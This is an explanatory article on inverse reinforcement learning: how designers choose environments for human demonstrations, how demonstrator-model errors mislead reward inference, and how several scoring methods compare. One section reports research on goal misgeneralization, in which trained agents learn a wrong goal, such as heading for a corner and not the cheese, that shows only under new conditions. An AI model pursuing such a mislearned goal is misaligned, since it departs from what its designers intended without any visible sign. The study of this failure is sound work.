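# Informative versus familiar environments for inferring rewards from human behaviour

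## Why designers choose the environment in which people demonstrate

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone values from what they do. These methods search for a reward function, which assigns each situation or action a number representing how much the person values it. The person whose behaviour serves as evidence is called the demonstrator. The environment consists of the layout in which the demonstrator acts, the available actions, and the rules for how situations change. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

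Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave IRL an early and influential formulation in 2000. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give an artificial agent a reward function that lets it behave well in some domain. Copying the demonstrator would be easier, but copied behaviour doesn't adapt well to new conditions. A robot that knows a driver's destination can look for another route when a road closes, which it could not do if it had only memorised the driver's turns. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) write in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward can, in principle, transfer to environments with different dynamics.

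Behaviour rarely shows exactly which reward function a person has. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes inferring rewards from behaviour as inherently ill-posed, because several reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour. The designer of an IRL study therefore starts with a set of candidate rewards, the reward functions that the demonstrator may have, and tries to narrow it. Identification means narrowing the set to the true reward, or to a group of rewards that lead to the same best behaviour wherever it matters.

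### A maze with three goal squares

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) uses a small maze to show why collecting more data may not help. Three squares are goals, each worth 1, and some squares hold lava, worth −1. The demonstrator needs to reach only one goal, and each step of delay cuts a goal's value by 10%. The designer can see the maze but doesn't know where the goals or the lava are.

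As an invented example, suppose the three goals lie 6, 10 and 14 steps from the starting square. From there, they are worth about 0.53, 0.35 and 0.23. A demonstrator who acts well walks to the nearest goal on every run.

The walk fits the true reward, but it fits equally well a reward under which the nearest square is worth 1 and the other two are worth nothing. It also fits some rewards under which the second goal is worth more than the first, because the second goal would have to be worth about 1.52 to justify the extra four steps. All these candidates predict exactly the same walk, so a designer who updates by Bayes' rule (multiplying the prior probability of each candidate by the probability of the observed walk under that candidate) ends with their relative probabilities unchanged, even after a hundred runs.

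Real demonstrators are less exact than this, and their occasional detours give some information about the other squares. But Villin and colleagues show that even when a demonstrator acts with some randomness, certain changes to the reward don't affect behaviour within a single environment, so the designer can't detect them by collecting more runs. One such change alters the value of a square that nobody can reach. Another, called potential shaping, adds a bonus for entering a square and a matching penalty for leaving it, so routes compare the same way as before.

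Changing the maze can separate candidate rewards that repeated demonstrations in the same maze cannot. If the designer blocks the corridor to the nearest goal, a demonstrator who values all three squares heads for the second, while one who values only the first has no reason to go there. A single run can then distinguish the two candidates. Kleine Buening and colleagues recovered all three goals from three mazes that their algorithm chose in turn. The altered maze has higher informativeness, which from here on means that, given a model of the demonstrator, the designer expects a demonstration there to reduce uncertainty about the reward more than one in the original maze would.

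Designers can often change the environment with little effort. Villin and colleagues observe that a robotics laboratory can change the weight or friction of an object in minutes and a driving simulator can change the road surface, whereas every demonstration takes up a skilled operator's time. When demonstrations are scarce, it makes sense to put effort into choosing where they happen.

### When several goals fit the training data

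The same ambiguity causes trouble in AI systems that learn by reinforcement. If two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training, a system can learn the wrong one and show no sign of it until conditions change, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralization. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese nearly always lay in the top left corner. Under the standard training method, the mouse learned to head for the corner unless the cheese lay elsewhere in at least roughly 10% of the training mazes. Training that sought out mazes where the mouse did badly worked at lower proportions, though not in every case, and the team still calls the problem critical and open. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown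 and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes and tested each on 276 pairings of objects, most of them new to it. A simple scoring scheme predicted the favoured object in about 90% of held-out pairs, and preferences from a first stage of training survived a second stage with a different goal. These agents were small networks in toy mazes, with one training run each, so the result is suggestive at most for the large systems whose multi-stage training prompted the study. A designer who infers a reward from human behaviour faces the ambiguity earlier, when working out what the reward is. If people only ever demonstrate with the cheese in the corner, their behaviour cannot rule out "go to the corner" as the goal, and a system trained on that reward will learn to seek the corner rather than the cheese.

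### The Boltzmann-rational model

To get from behaviour to reward, the designer needs a demonstrator model, an assumption about how a given reward leads to behaviour. "People always do the best thing" is one such model, but a single slip would then eliminate the true reward for good. Most work uses something more forgiving. In the Boltzmann-rational model, better actions are exponentially more likely than worse ones. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it, for a person choosing option c from a set of options when the reward function is r, essentially as:

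P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

The sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The number β, which is zero or more, measures how reliably the person picks the best option. In a maze, the options can be whole routes or single steps. If they are single steps, the value of each step includes the reward the person can expect after taking it.

At a junction where the left passage is worth 2 and the right passage 1, a person with β = 1 goes left with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73%. With β = 3 the probability is 95%, and with β = 0 it is 50%. It depends only on the product of β and the difference in value, so a careful person with mild preferences and a careless person with strong ones can behave identically. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that nobody can therefore estimate β from choices unless the designer already knows some reward to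 calibrate against.

β also fixes how much each choice counts as evidence. Suppose the designer is weighing two candidates, one under which left is better by 1 and one under which right is better by 1. The person goes left. With β = 1 the odds shift towards the first candidate by a factor of about 2.7, but with β = 3 they shift by a factor of about 20. A designer who thinks people more reliable than they are will therefore become sure too soon. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found, by theory and by experiment, that overestimating β does particular harm to the inferred reward.

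Researchers use this formula partly out of custom, and *Human irrationality* (2021) calls it the most popular stochastic model in reward inference. It can also be derived from principles. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the least committal description of someone who settles, on average, for a reward within a set margin of the best. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a second derivation, in which the formula describes the best policy for an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions and has limited energy for finding out which are good.

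Neither derivation accounts for how people improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) states that Boltzmann rationality is not itself a model of learning, which is a significant omission when the demonstrator is in a maze they have never seen. To cover demonstrators who are still learning, the paper adds a separate assumption that their estimates of value approach the truth over time.

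### Misspecification, and two kinds of error

Misspecification is a mismatch between the demonstrator model and how the person behaves. A person's mistakes cause a mismatch only when they differ in kind or frequency from those the model predicts. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) list some biases that behavioural economists have documented, such as short-sightedness and undue optimism, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also give an example that has more to do with inexperience than with bias. Someone steering a robotic arm through unfamiliar controls moves it badly, and a robot that treats the movements as deliberate infers the wrong goal.

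The most important question for the designer is whether people's mistakes favour some candidate rewards over others. Random errors do not, so they average out over many demonstrations, while systematic errors persist.

Suppose that, at the junction, left really is better by 1 and the designer assumes β = 1. A person whose slips are random in the way the model expects goes left about 73 times in 100, and the surplus of 46 left turns gives odds of about 10²⁰ to 1 in favour of the truth. Now suppose the person wrongly believes that the left passage floods, and goes right 60 times in 100. The surplus of 20 right turns gives odds of nearly half a billion to 1 in favour of the wrong candidate, and more runs would tend to increase those odds. The numbers are made up, but the same pattern appears whenever the person's error is strong enough to make the evidence favour the wrong candidate.

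Experienced people can also make systematic errors. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a commuter who can walk to work by several routes, of which B is the shortest, and who takes route A four days running. Given that the commuter's only goal is to reach the office, the usual Boltzmann model still predicts B with high confidence on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the others. But people repeat their choices out of habit, or because working out a better one takes effort. If the designer did not already know the goal, those four days would look like a preference for route A.

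A cruder repair is to keep the Boltzmann model and fit β to the person. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that a model fitted this way can approximate many known systematic biases, and that reward inference improves as a result. At the junction, though, lowering β would only slow the convergence on the wrong candidate, because each right turn still counts in favour of right as long as β is above zero. Fitting β can stop a designer from being overconfident, but it cannot by itself make biased evidence favour the correct candidate.

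### What a new environment costs

Moving a wall or a goal separates the candidate rewards. It also usually makes the environment less familiar, since people have rarely practised in layouts where their old habits don't settle what to do. Familiarity is how much practice the demonstrator has had in similar environments. It differs from how well the designer can model behaviour there. The commuter's walk to work is very familiar, yet the standard model still gets it wrong. A designer might also have a good model of the mistakes beginners make in a new maze, but building such a model takes data, and there is usually little of it for a new environment.

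What a designer can learn from a demonstration depends on the assumed model of the demonstrator, as an odd result from Villin and colleagues shows. They gave their selection method 100 random mazes to choose from, with a simulated expert as the demonstrator, and it often chose mazes in which no goal was reachable. They consider this sensible because an expert who follows the assumed model, shut in an open space without a goal, moves uniformly at random, which shows that the squares within reach are all worth the same. Kleine Buening and colleagues had said that unsolvable mazes yield no information. Both groups can be right about their own setting, but a person seems unlikely to behave like the simulated expert. A person might look for a hidden door or sit and wait for the experiment to end, and a designer who treated either behaviour as evidence about the value of the squares would draw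 a false conclusion.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their remedy for goal misgeneralization. The remedy needs a reliable reward signal in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, and they warn that in practice the reward may be misspecified in exactly these unusual cases.

So before moving the wall, the designer needs to know whether the errors people make in an unfamiliar environment can cancel what the designer gains by using it, or even leave the designer worse informed than the old maze would have. If they can, the designer also needs to know how to allow for those errors, both in choosing environments and in running the sessions.

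## Scoring how well an environment separates the candidate rewards

To find out whether people's errors can cancel the gain from a new environment, a designer first needs to estimate the gain. The designer lists the candidate rewards, predicts how the demonstrator would behave in the environment under each one, and scores how much those predictions differ. The designer can do this before anyone acts, so it is possible to score hundreds of layouts on a computer and build only one. Predicting the behaviour is the weak point, because it depends on a model of the demonstrator.

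### What one environment leaves open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much a single environment leaves undetermined about the reward. Their demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus, of weight λ, for keeping actions varied, and therefore follows the Boltzmann formula at every step, with β = 1/λ. They assume the designer knows λ, the rules of the environment, and the exact probability of every action in every situation. Learning those probabilities exactly would take unlimited demonstrations.

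Even with all that knowledge, the designer can pick any number v(s) for each situation s, and exactly one reward will both explain the behaviour and make v(s) the total value the person expects from s onwards:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in situation s, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′, and γ is the discount factor, 0.9 in the maze with three goals. The sum runs over every s′. A maze of 100 squares with four moves in each has 400 unknown rewards. The probabilities of the four moves add up to 1, so behaviour in each square gives three independent numbers, or 300 in all. That leaves 100 degrees of freedom, one for each square, however many runs the designer collects.

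A second environment with the same reward gives another such equation, with its own T and v. Setting the two expressions for r equal eliminates the reward and leaves 400 linear equations in 200 unknowns, which are the values of v in the two environments. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments "value-distinguishing" when these equations determine the unknowns up to a constant. They prove that behaviour in such a pair determines the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect choices.

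Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this definition into a test that a designer can run. For n squares, the reward is recoverable up to a constant if and only if

rank [ I − γ₁T₁(a)   I − γ₂T₂(a) ] = 2n − 1,

where the matrix has one such row of blocks for each action a, T₁(a) and T₂(a) are the tables of transition probabilities for that action in the two environments, and I is the identity matrix. The rank counts the independent equations, so 100 squares need 199. Nothing in the matrix comes from behaviour, and the designer can therefore check a pair of environments before recruiting anyone.

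The two environments can differ only slightly. Rolland and colleagues used a grid of 100 squares in which a move sometimes lands the agent on a random neighbouring square. Raising the chance of this from 20% to 40% was enough to satisfy the condition, and they recovered the reward from simulated experts. On this theory, a designer could keep a familiar layout and change only how often moves are random.

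Cao and colleagues point out that the stability of the inferred reward depends on how well-conditioned the equations are. When two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated action probabilities can become large errors in the reward. The theorems assume exact probabilities, but a few dozen runs from a person give only rough estimates. A designer with little data therefore has a reason to look for environments that differ more, though these are also likely to be less familiar.

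Some uncertainty about the reward remains no matter how many environments are observed. If a person enjoys sunshine but can't change the weather, their choices will never reveal that preference. Rolland and colleagues prove that when situations include a variable like this, which actions don't affect, the reward can't be identified even up to a constant. This often does no harm. They give a second rank condition for when every reward that fits the observed environments also produces the best behaviour in a new one. In a simulated grid with shifting wind, they never identified the reward, and after experts had acted under four wind patterns, a fifth added nothing. But the recovered reward was good enough to plan the best route under winds no expert had faced, which counts as success under the definition of identification used here.

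Shortening the list of candidate rewards can substitute for adding environments. In a simulated model of a firm's investment with 400 situations, two environments gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), the two environments determined all three weights exactly. This approach requires the true reward to be on the shorter list. Rolland and colleagues also acknowledge that people don't follow their idealised model of the expert. Their results extend to a wider family of models, but whether any of those describes people better is an open question.

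### If the designer could build anything

Amin and Singh (2016) studied how few environments are enough to identify a reward when the designer can build any environment, in an earlier paper titled *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They first set aside ambiguity that no experiment can remove, which they call representational unidentifiability and regard as harmless. Adding the same amount to every square, or multiplying every value by the same positive number, only changes the units. The remaining ambiguity is experimental unidentifiability, where two rewards differ by more than units but make the same behaviour optimal in the environments tried so far.

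Their demonstrator always acts optimally, so its choices show which option is better but not by how much, and they cannot recover the scale of the reward. Cao and colleagues can, because the mistakes of a person with a known β also show how much better one option is than another.

Amin and Singh's method starts with a knockout tournament. In the first environment, the designer pairs off the squares and lets the agent in each square either stay or move to the square paired with it. The designer then pairs the winners in the next environment, and so on. With 100 squares, seven rounds find the best square, and a similar tournament finds the worst. Then the agent in every other square chooses between staying there for good and a gamble that leads to the worst square with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The choice shows whether the square is worth more or less than the gamble,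 and the designer adjusts α to halve the remaining range. Seven halvings locate each square's value to within a hundredth of the distance between worst and best. About twenty environments are therefore enough, and this total grows only logarithmically with the number of squares.

The number of environments understates the work involved, because each one collects a decision from every square, and a human participant would face 98 gambles at a time. A binary search also never returns to the half it has discarded, so one careless early answer confines the rest of the search for that square to the wrong half. Nobody will have practised in these environments, since a single step can carry a person from any square to any other. Amin and Singh call such complete control over the environment unrealistic.

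In a follow-up, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) keep the layout fixed and add a known bonus to the person's own reward, changing the bonus from task to task. In every square the person can stay or move to a reference square whose value is set at zero. The designer raises and lowers the bonus to find the point at which the person stops preferring to stay. The number of demonstrations needed for accuracy ε grows with log(1/ε) and doesn't depend on the number of squares. The person must again act optimally, and each demonstration has to show what they do from every starting square. But because only the bonuses change, the person could in principle practise in the layout first, which none of the other methods allows as easily.

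The same paper covers a designer who cannot change the environment and can vary only the bonuses. The designer can then identify the reward if the person's available ways of behaving differ enough in how much time they spend in each square. If the person has no influence on where they end up, no bonus will help. When somebody else picks the tasks, the learner may need a number of corrections proportional to the number of squares, so in the worst case, letting the learner choose the tasks reduces the number of corrections needed by a factor of that size.

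### Three scores on one example

A real designer has a limited set of layouts and wants to know which to use next. Suppose a person wants to reach exactly one of three squares (red, blue or green), which is worth 1 to them, and the designer thinks the three equally likely. A run ends at the first coloured square, and each step of delay cuts the value by 10%. Three invented layouts are available:

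- **Corridor:** nine steps lead to a fork, from which three passages of three steps each lead to the three squares.
- **Star:** the fork is at the start, and each passage is twelve steps long.
- **Short maze:** a wall shuts off the green square. Two steps lead to a fork, with red one step to the left and blue one step to the right.

**Expected information gain** expresses informativeness as a number, usually in bits. If H stands for the uncertainty (entropy) of the designer's beliefs about the reward R, and o for a possible run, the gain is

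H(R) − Σ P(o) H(R | o).

With three equally likely candidates, the designer starts with log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits of uncertainty. In the corridor and the star, a person who never errs reveals the goal completely, so the gain is 1.58 bits. In the short maze, someone who wants green has no reason to prefer either turn, and the usual model assumes they choose at random. A left turn then leaves red with probability 2/3 and green with 1/3, so 0.92 bits of uncertainty remain. A right turn leaves blue with 2/3 and green with 1/3. The gain is therefore 0.67 bits either way.

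**Worst-case distinctiveness** is the largest number of steps a person can take along a best route before an observer can tell which goal they are heading for, so lower is better. The measure comes from goal recognition design, a branch of planning research on how to arrange a layout so that the goal becomes clear early. The corridor scores 9 and the star scores 0. The short maze scores 2, excluding green, which has no route there.

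**Maximin Bayesian regret** measures what the designer's present uncertainty would cost in an environment. It comes from Kleine Buening and colleagues, who define it as

max over T of min over π of E[ V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T) ].

T is the environment, π is a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation), V* is the most any policy can earn under reward R, and V is what π earns. E averages over the candidate rewards, weighted by their current probabilities. So for each environment, the designer finds the policy with the smallest average loss relative to V*, then picks the environment where that loss is largest.

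In the corridor and the star, a robot that has to guess goes to the wrong square two times in three and loses 0.9¹², or 0.28, each time, so the regret is 0.19. In the short maze, a robot that heads for red loses 0.9³, or 0.73, if the person wants blue. It loses nothing if the person wants green, because no policy could have reached green. The regret is therefore a third of 0.73, or 0.24.

| Layout | Information gain, no errors (bits) | Information gain, β = 3 (bits) | Worst-case distinctiveness (steps) | Regret |
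|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 1.58 | 0.71 | 9 | 0.19 |
| Star | 1.58 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Short maze | 0.67 | 0.44 | 2 | 0.24 |

The scores rank the environments differently because they measure different things. The star ranks first on worst-case distinctiveness, which suits an observer who has to react while the person is still walking. Information gain does not account for speed. The short maze ranks first on regret because a wrong guess loses the most reward there, even though a run in it can never confirm that the person wants green. Kleine Buening and colleagues count the link to lost reward as an advantage of regret over measures of uncertainty, since a designer who relies on uncertainty can waste demonstrations on learning the value of squares that no sensible route would visit.

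Each score uses the demonstrator model at a different point. In information gain, the model supplies the predictions directly. The β = 3 column uses the Boltzmann model and counts only the choice at the fork. The star drops from joint first to last in this column because its fork is twelve steps from any reward, and a difference that far away has little effect on the model's predictions. A designer who assumes people never err would rank the star above the short maze, while one who assumes β = 3 would rank it below.

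Worst-case distinctiveness assumes that people take the best route, so someone who looks into the wrong passage before turning back would mislead the observer at the first step. Trials with human participants come later.

The formula for regret does not include a model of the demonstrator. Using regret to choose where to collect demonstrations therefore assumes that people will behave differently when the stakes differ. If people turned at random in the short maze regardless of what they wanted, a run there would carry no information, but its regret would still be 0.24. The designer uses a demonstrator model only after a run, to update the probabilities of the candidate rewards, and from then on any mistake in the model also affects the next choice of environment.

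### Choosing by the share of candidates ruled out

Amin and Singh had used a stricter measure, related to information gain, for designers with a limited set of environments. They calculate the share of the remaining candidates that a demonstration would rule out in the worst case, and choose the environment where that share is largest. In the example, the corridor and the star are sure to rule out two of the three candidates, while the short maze may rule out only one. Choosing environments greedily in this way, one at a time, requires more environments than the best possible plan by at most a logarithmic factor. As before, this guarantee holds only if the demonstrator never errs.

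They tested the rule on a 10 × 10 grid in which the designer could put up walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The demonstrator was a simulated optimal agent, and the designer could see its entire policy. With only one maze, the best of the standard methods misjudged at least one square by more than 5. After 25 mazes picked by the greedy rule, the largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of drawing mazes at random. An error of 0.97 is about what a designer would get by overlooking one of the squares worth 1. The greedy rule needed 16 mazes to match the accuracy that random choice reached in 25.

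### ED-BIRL and ED-AIRL

Kleine Buening and colleagues built two methods around the regret score. ED-BIRL (environment design for Bayesian IRL) is for small problems such as the maze with three goals, and each round runs as follows:

1. Draw a sample of reward functions in proportion to their current probability, using the Boltzmann model to judge how well each explains the runs so far.
2. Average the sampled rewards and find the best policy for the average. Because value is linear in the reward, this is also the policy with the least average regret.
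3. Search for the environment in which that policy loses most against the best policies for the sampled rewards. If the designer can alter each square separately, the search can proceed square by square.
4. Observe the demonstrator there, add the runs to the data and start again.

They also prove that if the highest regret in the whole set of environments is zero, the average reward leads to optimal behaviour in all of them, so a designer could stop at that point. The proof assumes that the true reward still has some probability. If the designer's model of the demonstrator is wrong, regret can reach zero because the designer has become sure of a false reward. ED-BIRL also works from a finite sample of rewards, which may not include the true one.

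ED-AIRL is for problems too large for this kind of sampling. It builds on adversarial IRL, in which a network called the discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a learner's imitation, while the learner tries to make the two harder to tell apart. The designer then extracts a reward from the discriminator. To combine several environments, Kleine Buening and colleagues train a separate learner and discriminator for each, but make all the discriminators share one reward. They replace the missing probabilities with a set of rewards, each inferred from one environment alone, and the next environment they choose is the one where the shared reward does worst when measured against these separate estimates.

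Disagreement between the separate estimates is a cruder guide than a real probability distribution, because it may come from uncertainty about the reward or from poor inference, and the team found adversarial IRL unstable. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the number of policies to train grows with the square of the number of rounds.

### Results against randomly chosen environments

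In the small maze, ED-BIRL revealed the goals and the lava strips in three rounds of two runs each. Random mazes, in which each square had a 30% chance of becoming an obstacle, did not reveal all the goals in three rounds, and some cut the demonstrator off from every goal. In a second maze, random obstacles had still not revealed all the goals after eight rounds, even when the team kept them away from the starting corner. These results come from pictures of individual runs, so they don't establish how often each outcome occurs.

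The ED-AIRL experiments used a continuous maze, where the agent collects targets, and four simulated bodies from the physics simulator MuJoCo, with altered gravity and proportions. Each method received 50 demonstrations. ED-AIRL and its randomised counterpart spread these over five environments from a set of 20 (or from ten for the maze), while plain adversarial IRL took all 50 from one environment. New agents trained on the inferred rewards were then tested in ten environments where no expert had acted. The scores below are averages, scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100, with standard errors after the ± sign.

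| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |
| Ant | −86 ± 5 | −95 ± 3 | −97 ± 5 |

Choosing environments did better than picking them at random in the continuous maze and Swimmer, but worse in Hopper and HalfCheetah. In Ant, all three methods did worse than random behaviour. None of the differences between chosen and random environments reaches two standard errors, and the continuous maze figures come from only five runs. The evidence that several environments beat one is stronger, at least in Hopper, where both methods that used several scored about 20 points higher than the method that used one.

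The continuous maze provides the strongest evidence for choosing environments deliberately. Random variety did no better there than a single environment, and the advantage of choosing was largest in the harder test mazes, where the lower quartile of scores was 52 with choosing and 30 without. One learned reward shows why a single maze fails. The expert had always collected the targets in the order right, middle, left, and the reward inferred from those runs penalised an agent for collecting the other targets when the right one was blocked. The reward inferred from chosen mazes did not depend on the order in this way. Part of the advantage, however, came from avoiding useless environments. The researchers had deliberately included one in which the agent couldn't move, and ED-AIRL never chose it in five runs, while random choice sometimes used demonstrations on it.

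In Swimmer and Ant, two methods that copy the expert scored higher in testing than every method that inferred a reward. Their scores in Swimmer were 110 and 130. Inferring the reward helps little if good behaviour barely changes under new conditions.

No person took part in the experiments, although Kleine Buening and colleagues refer to a human expert throughout. The maze expert was a Boltzmann-rational program, the same kind of demonstrator that ED-BIRL assumes. The control experts were agents trained by reinforcement learning separately in each environment, so they were about as familiar with every altered environment as a demonstrator can be. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about human error.

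### Solvable for a planner, hard for a person

Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that their score generally leads to environments the expert can solve, because no policy earns any reward in an unsolvable environment, so the regret is close to zero. This is correct when a wall blocks every goal.

The short maze shows a gap in the argument, because it has the highest regret of the three layouts but a person who wants green cannot solve it. Regret is an average over candidates, so it can be high even in an environment that cannot be solved under the true candidate. A designer could close this gap by admitting only layouts in which every candidate's goal is reachable.

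Difficulty is harder to rule out, since V* is what a perfect planner would earn. If we add eight forks along the first nine steps of the corridor, each with a blind alley that looks as promising as the right way, the best routes are as long as before. The regret is therefore still 0.19, and the maze keeps the same rank among the three layouts. But a person who picks the right way nine times in ten at each fork will get past all eight without a mistake only 43% of the time. Discounting favours short routes, which probably helps a little, but the formula has no term for how hard a route is to find.

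## Predicting what errors an unfamiliar environment will produce

None of the scores accounts for how hard people find a layout. There are two reasons to expect more hard layouts at the top of the ranking than at the bottom, which would make this omission matter more.

### Why the best-scoring layouts tend to be unfamiliar

People practise in the places where they live and work, and they settle on actions that serve them well there. A designer has usually watched some of this behaviour before planning a new environment, and has ruled out the candidate rewards that don't fit it. The person's usual actions are therefore right under every remaining candidate. In the maze with three goals, walking to the nearest square is right whether the person values all three squares or only that one. To separate these candidates, the designer has to create a situation in which the best action is different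 for each, so the old habit can be right under at most one of them. The person has probably had little practice in such a situation.

The strength of this effect depends on what the designer has seen. The designer may have watched a commuter only on weekdays, but the commuter may also have years of practice at weekend walks that would distinguish between the same candidate rewards. It is therefore worth checking a person's other familiar environments before building a new one.

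The search itself also favours unfamiliar layouts, because it selects those whose scores the demonstrator model overstates. Suppose a designer scores 100 environments that would each yield 0.3 bits, and the scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 bits. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so the highest score averages about 0.55 bits, but a demonstration in that environment would still yield only 0.3. Each score is unbiased on its own, but the highest is almost certain to be too high. A longer search widens the gap, because the highest of 1,000 such scores would average about 0.62 bits.

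This calculation doesn't explain why the winner should be unfamiliar, because it gives every score the same spread of error. Scores are probably less accurate for layouts in which nobody has checked the model against human behaviour. Suppose all 100 environments are really worth 0.3 bits, but the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 for the 50 familiar environments and 0.15 for the 50 unfamiliar ones. The highest familiar score will then be about 0.41 bits and the highest unfamiliar score about 0.64, so an unfamiliar environment will almost always win. The designer needs data from people to correct this, because running the scoring program again with the same model will produce the same errors.

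Searching can still be worthwhile. If the true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around 0.3 bits, and all the scoring errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner scores about 0.65 bits on average and its true value averages about 0.48. That is much better than the 0.3 expected from picking an environment at random, but scoring error accounts for half of the winner's apparent lead.

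A new environment can also be informative and easy. Suppose a person stands at a fork they have never seen, with a red square two steps to the left and a blue square two steps to the right, both in plain view. The designer thinks they are equally likely to want red or blue. If people take the wrong turn 5% of the time, a single choice yields 0.71 bits out of a possible 1. Practice at this fork would add little, because the person already knows how to walk to something they can see.

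### Lack of practice without lack of a model

A designer can have a fairly good model of people who have had little practice. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a version of noughts and crosses, chosen to be new to players, in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of 36 squares. Forty people played against each other, and the researchers fitted a model of planning to each player. The model predicted 40.8% of held-out moves, far more than chance. When 30 observers who knew the game tried to tell the model's moves from human moves, they were right only 55.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's mistakes evidently looked like human ones, although it still missed most individual moves and the team had chosen a game simple enough to model.

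Chess experts, by contrast, have practised for years, yet van Opheusden and colleagues note that researchers have struggled to build models that accurately predict an individual player's moves. The designer therefore has to find out both how much practice people have had in similar environments and how well the model has predicted behaviour there.

### Video games without familiar cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people depend on familiar cues when an environment is new. They built a platform game where the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They also made altered versions, most of which changed only how things looked. They recruited 120 people online for each version, and nobody could play twice. They told players to finish as quickly as possible with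 the arrow keys, but didn't explain what finishing involved. Since everyone had the same task, differences in average time between versions reflect how hard the game was and not what the players valued.

| Version of the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Screen turned on its side, so that things fall sideways | about 3 |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 |
| Ladders that look normal but need a zigzag of key presses | 3.6 |
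| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream for enemies and spikes | 6.1 |
| Misleading empty space, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 |
| Objects hidden among coloured decoy blocks | 7.7 |
| All of these visual cues about objects removed | about 20 |

All versions of the game were equally new to their players, but players finished the original in under two minutes. Like the fork with two visible squares, it was new as a whole but made up of things people already understood. The last version was so hard that many players gave up, and Dubey and colleagues had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25. Its average of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty, because the time limit was 30 minutes and the players who gave up would presumably have been slow.

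The versions that differ only in appearance have the same layout, rules and shortest route. Information gain, worst-case distinctiveness and regret would therefore be the same for the 1.8-minute and 20-minute games, unless the demonstrator model included what players can see. Testing the layouts on a simulated agent might not reveal the problem either. Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game and found no significant difference when they disguised the objects, hid them among decoys or made empty space look solid, but the agent needed nearly twice as many moves when platforms no longer resembled each other.

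Players' times show how much trouble they had, but the order in which they reached the key and the door better indicates which candidate reward their mistakes would have favoured. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key first. With plain blocks in place of the objects, only 42 of the 120 players did. A designer who inferred what people wanted from these routes would conclude that the key mattered less to the second group, although both groups needed it equally.

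### Five kinds of error and how to anticipate them

To predict how an error will affect the inference, the designer has to work out which candidate the mistaken behaviour resembles. Suppose that in the maze with three goals, the corridor to the nearest square is blocked and the person values all three squares. Five kinds of error could prevent the designer from inferring that the person values all three.

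Random slips, such as a wrong turn or a mistimed key press, mainly make each run less informative. They should be most common where a run involves many decisions, the options are nearly equal in value, or the controls demand precision, and a designer can mark these places on a plan of the layout. A designer can also check where slips lead. If two of three passages end at blue squares, a person who turns at random will reach blue two-thirds of the time, and a designer who assumes that slips are rare will mistake this for a preference for blue.

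People who misunderstand how an environment responds may plan well for the environment they imagine. In the blocked maze, someone who thinks the barrier will open may wait in front of it, just as a person who valued only the nearest square might. The zigzag ladders in Dubey and colleagues' game looked like ordinary ladders but worked differently, and they doubled players' average time. Unfamiliar physics can mislead people in the same way, which matters for the Lunar Lander demonstrations discussed later. The designer can list every rule that differs from what the layout suggests, then plan the best route for someone who assumes the usual rule. If another candidate also predicts that route, the mistake will count as evidence for the wrong candidate on every run until the person learns the rule.

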